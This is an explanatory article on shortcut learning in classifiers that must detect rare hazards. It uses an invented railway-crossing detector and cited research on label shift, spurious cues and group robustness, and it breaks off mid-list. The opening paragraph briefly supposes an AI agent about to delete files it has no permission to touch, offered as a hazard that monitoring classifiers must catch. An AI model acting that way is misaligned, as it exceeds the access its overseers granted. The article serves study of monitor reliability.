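# Shortcut learning on rare hazards in perception and monitoring classifiers

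## Rare hazards, classifiers and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a program comes to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training examples. For example, a program that recognises cows by the grass beneath them fails when shown a cow on a beach. Such mistakes are more serious when the program has to detect a rare danger, such as a person lying on a railway line or an AI agent about to delete files it has no permission to touch. Developers have few examples of these events to train on, and those few often resemble one another in ways unrelated to the danger. Developers may not discover that the program learned the wrong thing until a real case occurs, possibly years later.

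A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a camera image, an X-ray or a stretch of text, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "hazard" or "harmless". People label a collection of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, so nobody writes down the rule it uses. The developers then check the classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. This check is reliable only to the extent that the test set resembles the inputs the classifier receives in use.

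### From score to alarm

A classifier of this sort outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys it chooses a threshold, and any input that scores above the threshold sets off the alarm. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, uses a spam filter as an example. At a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the second does. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. Google warns against using 0.5 as a default when the labels are imbalanced or when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, and both are usually true of rare hazards.

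An invented example makes the bookkeeping concrete. A camera watches a level crossing, where a road runs across a railway at the same height, and a classifier must flag any image in which a person is lying on the track. Suppose that the camera takes 10,000 images, that 20 of them show such a person, and that the alarms fall like this:

| | Person lying on the track | Nobody lying on the track |
|---|---|---|
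| Alarm | 16 | 48 |
| No alarm | 4 | 9,932 |

Recall is the share of real hazards that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the share it does not flag, 4 of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real hazards, 16 of 64, or 25%. The base rate is how often the hazard occurs among all cases in use, 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall matters to a person on the track, while precision matters to the signaller, who must look into every alarm even though three out of four are false. Accuracy, the share of all images the classifier gets right, is about 99.5%, but it is of little use to either of them because a classifier that never raised an alarm would reach 99.8%.

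Unlike recall and precision, AUC (also written AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* also describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 1.0 means that every hazard scores higher than every harmless case, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a classifier can have an excellent AUC and still miss most hazards if its threshold is too high. Google recommends AUC for comparing models on roughly balanced data, but data on rare hazards are almost never balanced.

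Label imbalance means that some labels have far more training examples than others. Researchers call a dataset with many rare labels long-tailed, a label with many examples a head class, and a label with few a tail class. A rare hazard class is the label for a dangerous situation that makes up a very small share of a system's inputs. Imbalance in the training data need not match the base rate in use. For example, a developer can stage accidents until hazards fill half the training set, even though they remain rare at real crossings.

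Such a mismatch is a case of distribution shift, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between the data a classifier trained on and the data it receives in use. If only the frequency of the labels changes, the shift is a label shift. But the hazards may also look different from those in the training set, and changing the number of hazards does not correct for that.

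### Core features, cues and groups

At the crossing, a person on the track makes the label "hazard" true, so the person is the core feature. The classifier also receives the rest of the image, including the light, the weather, the person's clothes and the camera angle. Any of these is a spurious cue if it goes with the label in training but not reliably in use. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a cue.

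*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey meant to standardize the field's vocabulary, makes the same distinction more formally. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task, and a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore contain a spurious cue that a model never uses. Relevance depends on what people want from the classifier. In the survey's running example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird itself, so the background is spurious. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant. Likewise, an orange vest at the crossing is a spurious cue for a classifier that detects people in danger, but a relevant feature for one that checks whether track workers are wearing their vests.

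Spurious cues have two origins. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the survey calls the link between bird and background world-induced. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is sampling-induced, because the link comes from data collection. Staged hazards are especially prone to sampling-induced links, which have no particular reason to hold outside the dataset.

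A widely used test for the harm done by shortcut learning also uses bird pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. They divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of label (waterbird or landbird) and cue (water or land background). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After standard training, the classifier's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. With photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. When the worst group is small, its errors have little effect on the average.

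### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

Psychologists knew of this problem in animals long before anyone trained a classifier. In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany named Hans appeared to do arithmetic in public, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to the questioner, whose posture and face grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. His owner did not know he was giving the horse cues. Such cases have been called the "Clever Hans effect" ever since.

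Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a machine counterpart to Clever Hans in an image classifier that recognised horses. They compared this classifier with a deep neural network on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. Both had excellent test accuracy, but each had learned a shortcut that the accuracy did not reveal. The researchers computed how much each pixel in individual pictures contributed to the score. For the neural network, the important pixels were on the horse and rider, while for the other classifier they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A later analysis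 of the whole collection showed that the neural network identified aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of shortcut learning, arguing that it underlies many seemingly separate failures of neural networks. Their examples include the cow on the beach and a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

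Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a classifier might learn by how well each generalizes. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that also succeed on new examples of the same kind include both the intended rule and any shortcuts, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish them. In a toy demonstration, they trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the old arrangement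 could not have shown whether the network was using shape, position or pixel count.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but badly under more demanding conditions, while the 2024 survey defines it by what the model relies on. The two definitions cover much the same cases with cows, but with rare hazards they can classify the same rule differently for a long time, because a rule may rely on a spurious cue for years before the first real hazard tests it. The older names are still in use. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as terms for the same phenomenon.

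### The orange vest

The invented level crossing still needs a training set. Real accidents there are too few to learn from, and using volunteers would be unsafe, so railway staff stage the hazard with a dummy. On a few bright days they lay it across the rails in an orange safety vest and take 200 pictures. Another 20,000 harmless pictures come from ordinary operation, half by day and half by night, and none of them happens to contain an orange vest. The developers shuffle all the pictures and set aside a quarter as the test set, which contains 50 staged hazards and 5,000 harmless images.

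Real projects work under similar constraints. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,205 images taken by a camera on a locomotive at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany, with amateur actors on and around the track. For safety, the train only moved away from the actors. All the recording took place on a single day in April 2024, and the dataset has no night scenes. It does include a person lying on the tracks, which earlier open datasets of this kind lacked. Unlike the invented railway, the project also took precautions against spurious cues. The team filmed people with and without warning jackets, and left faces unblurred because a classifier might otherwise learn to detect the blurring instead of the person.

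Suppose one detector gives a high score to a human shape lying across the rails, and another to a patch of orange on the rails. On the test set, both flag all 50 hazards and none of the 5,000 harmless images, so both have a recall of 100%, a precision of 100% and an AUC of 1.0. Because they flag the same images, no count of hits and misses from this test set can distinguish them. But the orange detector would miss a man in a dark coat who collapsed on the crossing, and it would raise a false alarm for an orange vest that fell off a maintenance cart. The person detector would classify both correctly.

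Daylight is a weaker cue than the vest, because half of the harmless images also have it. A rule that scored every daytime image 1 and every night image 0 would reach an AUC of only 0.75, because each hazard would outrank the night images but tie with the daytime ones, and a tie counts as half. Removing the vest does not by itself leave only the intended rule, however, because a rule that looked for a human shape *in daylight* would also be perfect on the test set. That rule would miss the man in the coat if he fell after dark.

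Worst-group accuracy would expose the vest detector, whose accuracy on hazards without a vest is zero. But this metric can't be computed here because neither the training set nor the test set contains a hazard without a vest. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, had 56 examples of their rare group, waterbirds on land.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models for images, medical scans, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. Models that performed equally well on the ordinary test performed differently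 on tests built to probe particular weaknesses.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a spurious cue improves the test score. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best possible score on that test requires using the ink. At the crossing there is no such conflict, because the person detector and the vest detector score exactly the same, and nothing in the data leads training to one over the other.

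An invented example cannot show how often classifiers miss rare hazards because of shortcuts. That depends on whether rarity, combined with a shift between training and use, causes classifiers to learn shortcuts or is only correlated with them. It also matters whether anyone notices when a deployed classifier misses a hazard for this reason, since the classifier is often what is meant to report it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from collections of still images, like the birds on the wrong background, so it is unclear whether the findings hold for AI agents, which take in camera images, screens or text and then act on them.

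## What label imbalance and distribution shift do, separately and together

A change in how often hazards occur is a simpler problem than shortcut learning, and arithmetic can correct for most of it. This correction fails when real hazards also look different from those in the training set.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose the developers of the level-crossing classifier stage accidents until half the training images show a person on the track, while only 1 in 100,000 images shows one in use. Suppose also, for now, that real hazards look exactly like the staged ones and that the harmless images have not changed. This is pure label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) addresses this problem, with medical diagnosis as its motivating case. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its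 symptoms changing.

The correction is easiest to derive in odds, meaning the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds of a hazard, given the image = likelihood ratio × label odds

The likelihood ratio is how probable this image is among hazards, divided by how probable it is among harmless cases. The label odds are the share of hazards divided by the share of harmless cases, which is 1 in the training set and 1 to 99,999 in use. Under a pure label shift the likelihood ratio stays the same, because it depends only on what the cases within each label look like. So it is enough to take out the old label odds and put in the new ones:

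new odds = old odds × (new label odds ÷ old label odds)

An image that scores 0.99 has old odds of 99. Multiplying by 1/99,999 gives new odds of about 0.00099, so roughly one in a thousand images with this score would show a person. The score was correct for data in which half of all images show a hazard. An image would need a score of 0.99999 to have an even chance of showing a person. A signaller willing to check 99 false alarms for every real one could set the threshold at about 0.999.

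With two labels, this correction never changes the order of the scores, so it leaves AUC unchanged and has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a hazard scores lower than most harmless images, the correction can't make the classifier flag it without flagging those images too.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among images like those in training that score 0.99, 99% are hazards. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that modern neural networks are not calibrated, and recommends recalibrating the scores before applying the correction. At the crossing, if only 90% of images scoring 0.99 were hazards, the old odds would be 9 instead of 99, and the corrected probability would be eleven times lower.

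Someone also has to know the new base rate. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data, working backwards from how often the classifier raises an alarm. For two labels their method reduces to:

base rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that set off an alarm, and both it and recall are measured on labelled test images. The method can work with an inaccurate classifier, but in practice it fails when hazards are very rare. With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, hazards that occur once in 100,000 images add only 0.0008 percentage points to the alarm rate. Developers who measured the false alarm rate on 5,000 harmless images would know it to within about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than a hundred times what the hazards add. Accident records would probably be more useful to the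 railway. Estimators continue to improve, but the evidence comes from easier problems. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports beating the previous best method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs.

### How the orange vest breaks the correction

Every staged victim at the crossing wears an orange vest. Suppose only 1 in 50 real victims wears one, and 1 in 10,000 harmless images shows an orange vest lying on the rails. The hazards in use then look different from those in training, which violates the assumption behind the correction.

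In the training set, every image without orange was harmless. In use, 98% of hazards and 99.99% of harmless images lack orange, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, so the absence of orange is hardly evidence at all. A vest detector might still give the man in the dark coat a score of 0.01. The correction would lower this to about 1 in 10 million, although the absence of a vest only justifies a probability close to the base rate of about 1 in 100,000. The estimate of the base rate would also be wrong. Because the vest detector had perfect recall and no false alarms on the test set, the formula returns its alarm rate in use unchanged, and the railway would conclude that people lie on the track ten times as often as they do.

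Pure label shifts are uncommon in practice. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where treatment protocols, the ages of the people infected and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases. It tested 13 popular methods for adapting a classifier to unlabelled new data on 560 pairs of training and deployment datasets, including many in which both the label frequencies and the appearance of the cases change. The methods often helped when the label frequencies did not change, but when the frequencies shifted severely, the adapted classifiers tended to do worse than unadapted ones. Balancing the data during training and then reweighting the scores by the estimated new frequencies, much as in the calculation above, often recovered 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large shifts. The correction can therefore be worth making even when its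 assumption is only roughly true. However, *RLSbench* is concerned with fairly restricted changes of appearance, and a training set in which every victim wears a vest is far outside that range.

### Three terms and four shifts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a framework that covers the vest and the base rate together. They treat each input as a set of core features plus a list of attributes, such as clothing, weather or camera, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as a product:

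probability of the label, given the input = core-feature term × attribute term × label term

The core-feature term measures how strongly the core features indicate the label. The label term is the label's frequency, the only thing that changes in a pure label shift. The attribute term is the frequency of the attributes among cases with this label and these core features, divided by their frequency among all cases with these core features.

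Suppose some training images show only a blurred shape on the rails. Half of these shapes are people, and orange appears on every person and on nothing else. The attribute term for "hazard" is then 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so orange raises the probability of a hazard from 50% to 100%. If orange is equally common on people and other shapes in deployment, the term should be 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

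Yang and colleagues define four basic shifts by how the attribute and label terms change. We can illustrate all four with the crossing if we add a second camera on its south side.

| Shift | Difference between training and use | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label in training but not in use | Every staged hazard has an orange vest, and no harmless picture does |
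| Attribute imbalance | An attribute value is much rarer than others in training but not in use | The south camera supplied 5% of the pictures under either label, but supplies half of the images in use |
| Class imbalance | A label has far fewer training examples than others, but counts equally in the test | The training data have 200 hazards and 20,000 harmless pictures |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value never occurs in training but does occur in use | Staff took all the pictures in summer, and in January the track is under snow |

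Yang and colleagues' definition of class imbalance assumes that the labels are equally common in the test data, but people on the track are even rarer when the classifier is in use than in the training set. The definition still fits if the railway gives equal weight to recall on hazards and accuracy on harmless images, as worst-group accuracy does.

All four shifts can affect the hazard class at once, and the small number of hazards makes the other three worse. The south camera took 5% of the pictures for each label, which is 1,000 harmless pictures but only 10 hazards. That may be enough harmless pictures to learn from but too few hazards. The training set has no pictures from the south camera of a person without a vest lying in snow. The hazards in a small set are also more likely to share a feature by chance. Several datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark combine three of the shifts,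 including the waterbirds and a collection of chest X-rays whose smallest group makes up 0.2% of the training images, but none combines all four.

The framework describes the data, but a trained classifier may not follow it. In a clear picture, the human shape alone determines the label, so the attribute term is 1 and the vest adds nothing to an ideal prediction. Training may still produce a vest detector, because it fits the pictures just as well. The framework also assumes that core features work the same way in training and in use, which is doubtful for hazards that come in many forms.

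### What the benchmark found

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They compared each algorithm with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. In the setting they considered hardest and most realistic, neither the training data nor the validation data (labelled examples set aside for choosing among models) recorded each example's attributes.

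The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance. They made little difference under attribute imbalance and tended to do slightly worse than ordinary training on attribute generalisation.

A second experiment helps explain the pattern. Yang and colleagues balanced the training data separately for the two parts of a neural network, the feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and the final layer, which turns those numbers into scores. Balancing for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 points under class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalisation. Balancing for the feature extractor helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. Under spurious correlation and class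 imbalance, ordinary training had apparently often learned usable features, but the final layer gave them the wrong weights. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, retraining the final layer on balanced labels raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%. On NICO++, an image collection in which some groups have no training examples, the same procedure lowered it from 35.0% to 33.3%.

Model selection also mattered. Training produces many versions of a classifier, and developers keep the one that does best on the validation data. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with an ideal choice made using the test results, and choosing by AUC lowered it by 8.4 points. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the classifier handles worst, lowered it by only 1.8 points. This method is easy to adopt because it does not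 require a record of the attributes.

This result does not apply to the invented railway. Selecting by worst-class accuracy can find the better model only if the validation data contain some of the difficult cases, though they need not be marked as difficult. The railway's validation data would contain none, so the vest detector and the person detector would tie, as they did on the test set.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision on any label. A classifier chosen because it misses few hazards in any group may therefore give the signaller many false alarms.

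### What later work changed

Of the earlier findings, the lack of progress on attribute generalisation has held up least well. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layer with a group of classifiers trained to differ from one another, and reported gains on all three attribute-generalisation datasets they tested. Part of the improvement over earlier results came from better ordinary training. On ImageNetBG, which tests objects against changed backgrounds, longer training with more varied images raised worst-group accuracy from 76.8% to 86.4%, and the new method added only 1.7 points. On Living17, whose test images show unseen subtypes of animals, their weaker baseline reached 48.0%, compared with the 27.7% reported by Yang and colleagues. That 20.3-point difference is larger than the method's gain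 on any of the three datasets. On NICO++, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%, but accuracies of one third and one half, repeated exactly across runs, suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

The gains on class imbalance were more fragile than the benchmark suggested. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that showing the rare label more often, or giving it more weight, could make worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on. They think the network overfits the few examples of a rare group inside the rare label, such as blond men in the celebrity photographs. Discarding pictures of the common label worked better on those photographs but did harm on the waterbirds, because it also discarded many of the few landbirds over water. Whether balancing the labels helps therefore depends on which label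 the small groups fall under, and developers often don't know that.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, varied both the share of each label and, separately within each label, how often the spurious cue matched it. This gave 343 training mixes for each of four datasets. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the fully balanced one. In their mathematical model, the balanced mix reached 92.1% accuracy averaged over the groups, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. The harm from label imbalance therefore depends on how the cue is distributed within each label. But the experiments varied each quantity only from 12.5% to 87.5%, and a hazard class that makes up 1% of the training set and always has the cue lies well outside that range.

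There is less direct evidence that label imbalance makes classifiers rely more on the wrong features. Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, trained a classifier for diabetic eye disease on 100 images, with either 50 or 25 showing the disease. With fewer diseased images, accuracy rose slightly, from 71.9% to 73.2%, while the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts both labels equally, fell from 0.621 to 0.568. They suggest that imbalance encourages the model to use features informative about only one label. The result is compatible with that, but simply training on too few images of diseased eyes would produce the same drop.

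Model selection without attribute records has worked better. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups the validation data by true label and by the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) selects models by their worst accuracy across several environments inferred from the data. Both still need validation examples that contradict the cue, and the railway lacks such examples.

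### Telling the causes of a miss apart

If the man in the dark coat collapses on the crossing and the signaller receives no alarm, at least five faults could explain it, and each needs a different test.

The failure may lie outside the classifier. The camera may have frozen, the software may have cropped the man out of the image, or an alarm may have gone off without reaching the signaller. Investigators can rerun the classifier offline on the exact image it received. If the score is above the threshold, the fault came after the classifier. If the man is missing from that image but visible in the camera's own recording, the fault came before the classifier. Staging a hazard in front of the camera and checking whether the signaller receives the alarm tests the whole chain.

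A badly set threshold is the next thing to rule out, because the test needs only stored scores. If the man scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.95, investigators can recount the past month's alarms at 0.90. The threshold was too high if lowering it catches him and other known hazards and adds only a few alarms a day. But if catching him would require a threshold so low that half of all images set off an alarm, the classifier ranks him among the harmless cases, and no threshold will help.

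Investigators can test for a shortcut by changing only the suspected cue. For example, they can photograph a dummy on the rails in the same position and light, once in an orange vest and once in a dark coat. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.05 without the vest, the classifier depends on the vest, and a vest lying on the rails by itself should also score high. They repeat this in many positions because one pair of pictures proves little. Researchers do the same with composite images, as when Pan and colleagues generated versions of the waterbird data with foreground and background chosen separately. The classifier may react to traces of the editing, so editing something irrelevant by the same method provides a control.

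If the score is low both with and without the vest, even when the dummy lies as it did in training, the classifier may never have learned the core feature. To check, developers freeze the feature extractor and retrain only the final layer on new pictures in which vests are equally common under both labels. If the retrained classifier recognises other people without vests, the extractor had learned something usable about human shapes and the old final layer gave it too little weight. The 8.1-point gain that Yang and colleagues obtained under spurious correlation suggests that this often happens. If recall stays low despite plenty of new pictures, the extractor probably never learned the feature. With only a dozen new hazards, however, recall could stay low because there were too few examples.

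The last possibility is an unseen subtype, a form of the hazard that the training set did not contain. A classifier trained on people lying flat may miss someone crouching, or a wheelchair stuck between the rails. Yang and colleagues would count this as attribute generalisation, but here the unfamiliar attribute belongs to the hazard, so changing clothes or backgrounds will not reveal it. Investigators hold the surroundings constant and vary the hazard, for example by posing the dummy lying, sitting and crouching in the same vest and light. If the score drops only for crouching, and the training set has no crouching people, the unseen subtype is the cause.

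Several of these faults can contribute to the same miss. If removing the vest lowers the man's score from 0.99 to 0.60, the classifier still detects him at a threshold of 0.50, which hides the shortcut, but misses him at 0.95. Lowering the threshold would catch this man but leave the shortcut in place, and the next victim's score might fall further. Investigators should therefore still try changing the cue even if lowering the threshold fixes the miss.

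All of these tests require cases whose true labels are known, except the tests for some failures outside the classifier. Some methods predict a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets with a strong spurious correlation. Five of them did not fail in a separate test on the PACS dataset, where there was no strong spurious correlation and they predicted accuracy separately for the cases with each label. Investigators at the crossing could not sort their cases by label without already knowing the labels.

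## Why a few examples make an accidental cue look reliable

The orange vest appears in every hazard picture at the invented crossing because the railway's staff put it there. When hazard pictures are few, a cue can also match the label by accident. If staff stage the hazard ten times and leave everything else to chance, the sky might be cloudy all ten times, or the dummy's head might always point north. Each such coincidence is unlikely, but a picture has so many features that a few of them will probably match the label.

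### Counting coincidences

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate the odds for a simple case. Take a yes-or-no cue, such as a cloudy sky, that has nothing to do with the label and is "yes" in half of all pictures. If the training set has n hazards and each is an independent draw, all of them have "yes" with probability (1/2)^n. All of them have "no" with the same probability, and a cue that is always absent from hazards is as useful to a classifier as one that is always present. Adding the two gives:

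probability that the cue has the same value in all n hazards = (1/2)^n + (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n)

With a single hazard the probability is 1, because every feature of that one picture goes with the label. Each further hazard halves it. Now suppose that a picture has 10,000 independent cues of this kind. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the number that should match by chance:

| Hazards (n) | Probability that a given cue matches | Expected matches among 10,000 cues |
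|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | about 20 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | about 0.02 |

Ten more hazards therefore reduce the expected number of accidental cues from about 20 to almost none. The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, but three or four more hazards would be enough to offset ten times as many cues.

### Two hundred pictures that count as ten

The formula assumes that every hazard is an independent draw. If that were true, the railway's 200 hazard pictures should protect it from coincidences. But suppose the pictures come from 10 staging sessions of 20 pictures each, and the weather, the light and the dummy's clothes stay the same throughout a session. For any cue that is fixed within a session, the 200 pictures count as 10. Such a cue matches all 200 with probability 1 in 512, so about 20 out of 10,000 would match. Only cues that vary from one picture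 to the next, such as a bird flying past, are tested against all 200 pictures separately.

If the ten sessions took place on only three days, a cue that stays fixed for a whole day has only three chances to vary, and a quarter of such cues will match on all three. The RailGoerl24 recordings all come from one day, so its hazards count as a single example for these cues. The number of separate occasions is a better guide than the number of pictures to which accidental cues a hazard dataset can rule out.

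The same grouping affects the test set. The invented railway's developers shuffled their pictures before setting a quarter aside, so the training and test sets both contained pictures from every session, with the same accidental cues. Reserving whole sessions for testing would help. If a cue matched the label by chance in eight training sessions, there is a 3 in 4 chance that it fails to match in at least one of two held-out sessions. This test would still not reveal reliance on the vest, because staff used it in every session.

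### What harmless pictures can rule out

Harmless pictures can expose a coincidence among the hazards. If the sky was cloudy in all ten staging sessions but in only half of the harmless pictures, a rule that flags every cloudy picture will raise a false alarm on that half. A few harmless pictures are enough to reveal this, because the share with the cue will typically fall within about 5 percentage points of its true value among 100 pictures, and within about half a point among 10,000. Hackstein and Bender conclude that a surplus of harmless examples partly makes up for a shortage of hazards.

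Combinations of cues are harder to rule out. Suppose all ten hazards happen to share 20 cues. Each cue fits half of the harmless pictures, but a rule that requires all 20 fits only about one harmless picture in a million, so a collection of 20,000 would probably contain no exception. New hazards would satisfy the rule just as rarely, so a classifier that learned it would miss nearly all of them. This is overfitting, which ordinary testing can catch if the test hazards come from separate occasions.

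Harmless pictures also help little if the cue is rare among them. Hackstein and Bender's example is the copyright tag on the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. Almost no picture without a horse had the tag, so almost nothing in the data contradicted the rule "tag means horse". Similarly, if 1 in 10,000 harmless pictures shows an orange vest on the rails, a collection of 20,000 will contain about two on average, and about one such collection in seven will contain none. Even with two exceptions, the vest detector would be wrong on only 2 of the railway's 20,200 pictures.

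A rare cue seldom appears on every hazard by chance, though. A cue found in 1% of pictures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on two independent hazards, and a 1 in a million chance of appearing on three. When many hazards share a feature that harmless pictures lack, the feature more likely comes from a common source, such as one photographer's tag or one cupboard of safety vests. People who have few real hazards to photograph tend to get their examples from a single source, so scarcity makes shared cues more likely.

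A network does not always learn a cue that is available to it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious cue. They used three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small images, picked one class in each, and added an artificial pattern to between one and several thousand of that class's training images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. Three altered examples were enough to raise this count significantly in every collection, for both classes they tried, when the pattern was fixed random noise spread over the whole image. Small, localised patterns generally had a weaker effect.

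Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri also describe an earlier case involving a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. A classifier trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

These experiments show how quickly a network can learn a cue that nothing in the training data contradicts, but they are more relevant to false alarms than to misses. The altered class also had thousands of unaltered examples, and accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so the networks had learned the pattern in addition to the core feature. A rare hazard class might have no examples without the cue, and a network could then fit the training data without learning the core feature.

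### One hundred cancer images and a hospital cue

Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of surplus harmless examples using Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The classifier has to recognise cancer, and the hospital is a natural spurious cue because each hospital's slides have a characteristic colour. The training set had only 100 cancer images (positives). The hospital cue was present in 90% of them and in 10% of the healthy images (negatives). Hackstein and Bender then increased the number of negatives from 1 to 30 per positive.

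Hackstein and Bender averaged the classifier's accuracy over four groups: cancer and no cancer, each with and without the cue. The average was lowest when there were equal numbers of positives and negatives. The classifier then relied partly on colour saturation, which reflected the hospital, instead of colour temperature, which reflected the cancer. As they added negatives, the average rose and the four groups became more distinct in the network's internal features. The average fell at 30 negatives per positive, which they attribute to the harm that severe imbalance does to training.

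The composition of the data may explain why adding negatives helped only to a limited extent. Going from one negative per positive to thirty raises the number of healthy images with the cue from 10 to 300. But the number of cancer images without the cue stays at 10, and those are the examples that could teach the classifier to find cancer when the cue is missing. The extra negatives also did not make the cue less predictive in training. The classifier trained on batches with equal numbers of each label, so the rule "cue means cancer" was right about 90% of the time at every ratio. The improvement probably came from the greater variety of healthy tissue, as Hackstein and Bender suggest.

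This experiment does not test the coincidence formula, because the researchers set the cue's strength themselves and never varied the number of positives. An average over four groups can also rise because the classifier raises fewer false alarms on healthy tissue, even if it misses as many cancers as before.

### Correcting the classifier with edited images

To remove shortcuts, Hackstein and Bender use a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A counterfactual here is an edited copy of an image, altered as little as possible, that changes the classifier's answer. At the crossing the method would go as follows:

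1. Train a classifier on the imbalanced data.
2. Have an image generator edit a hazard picture until the classifier answers "harmless". For a vest detector, the easiest edit might be to turn the orange vest grey.
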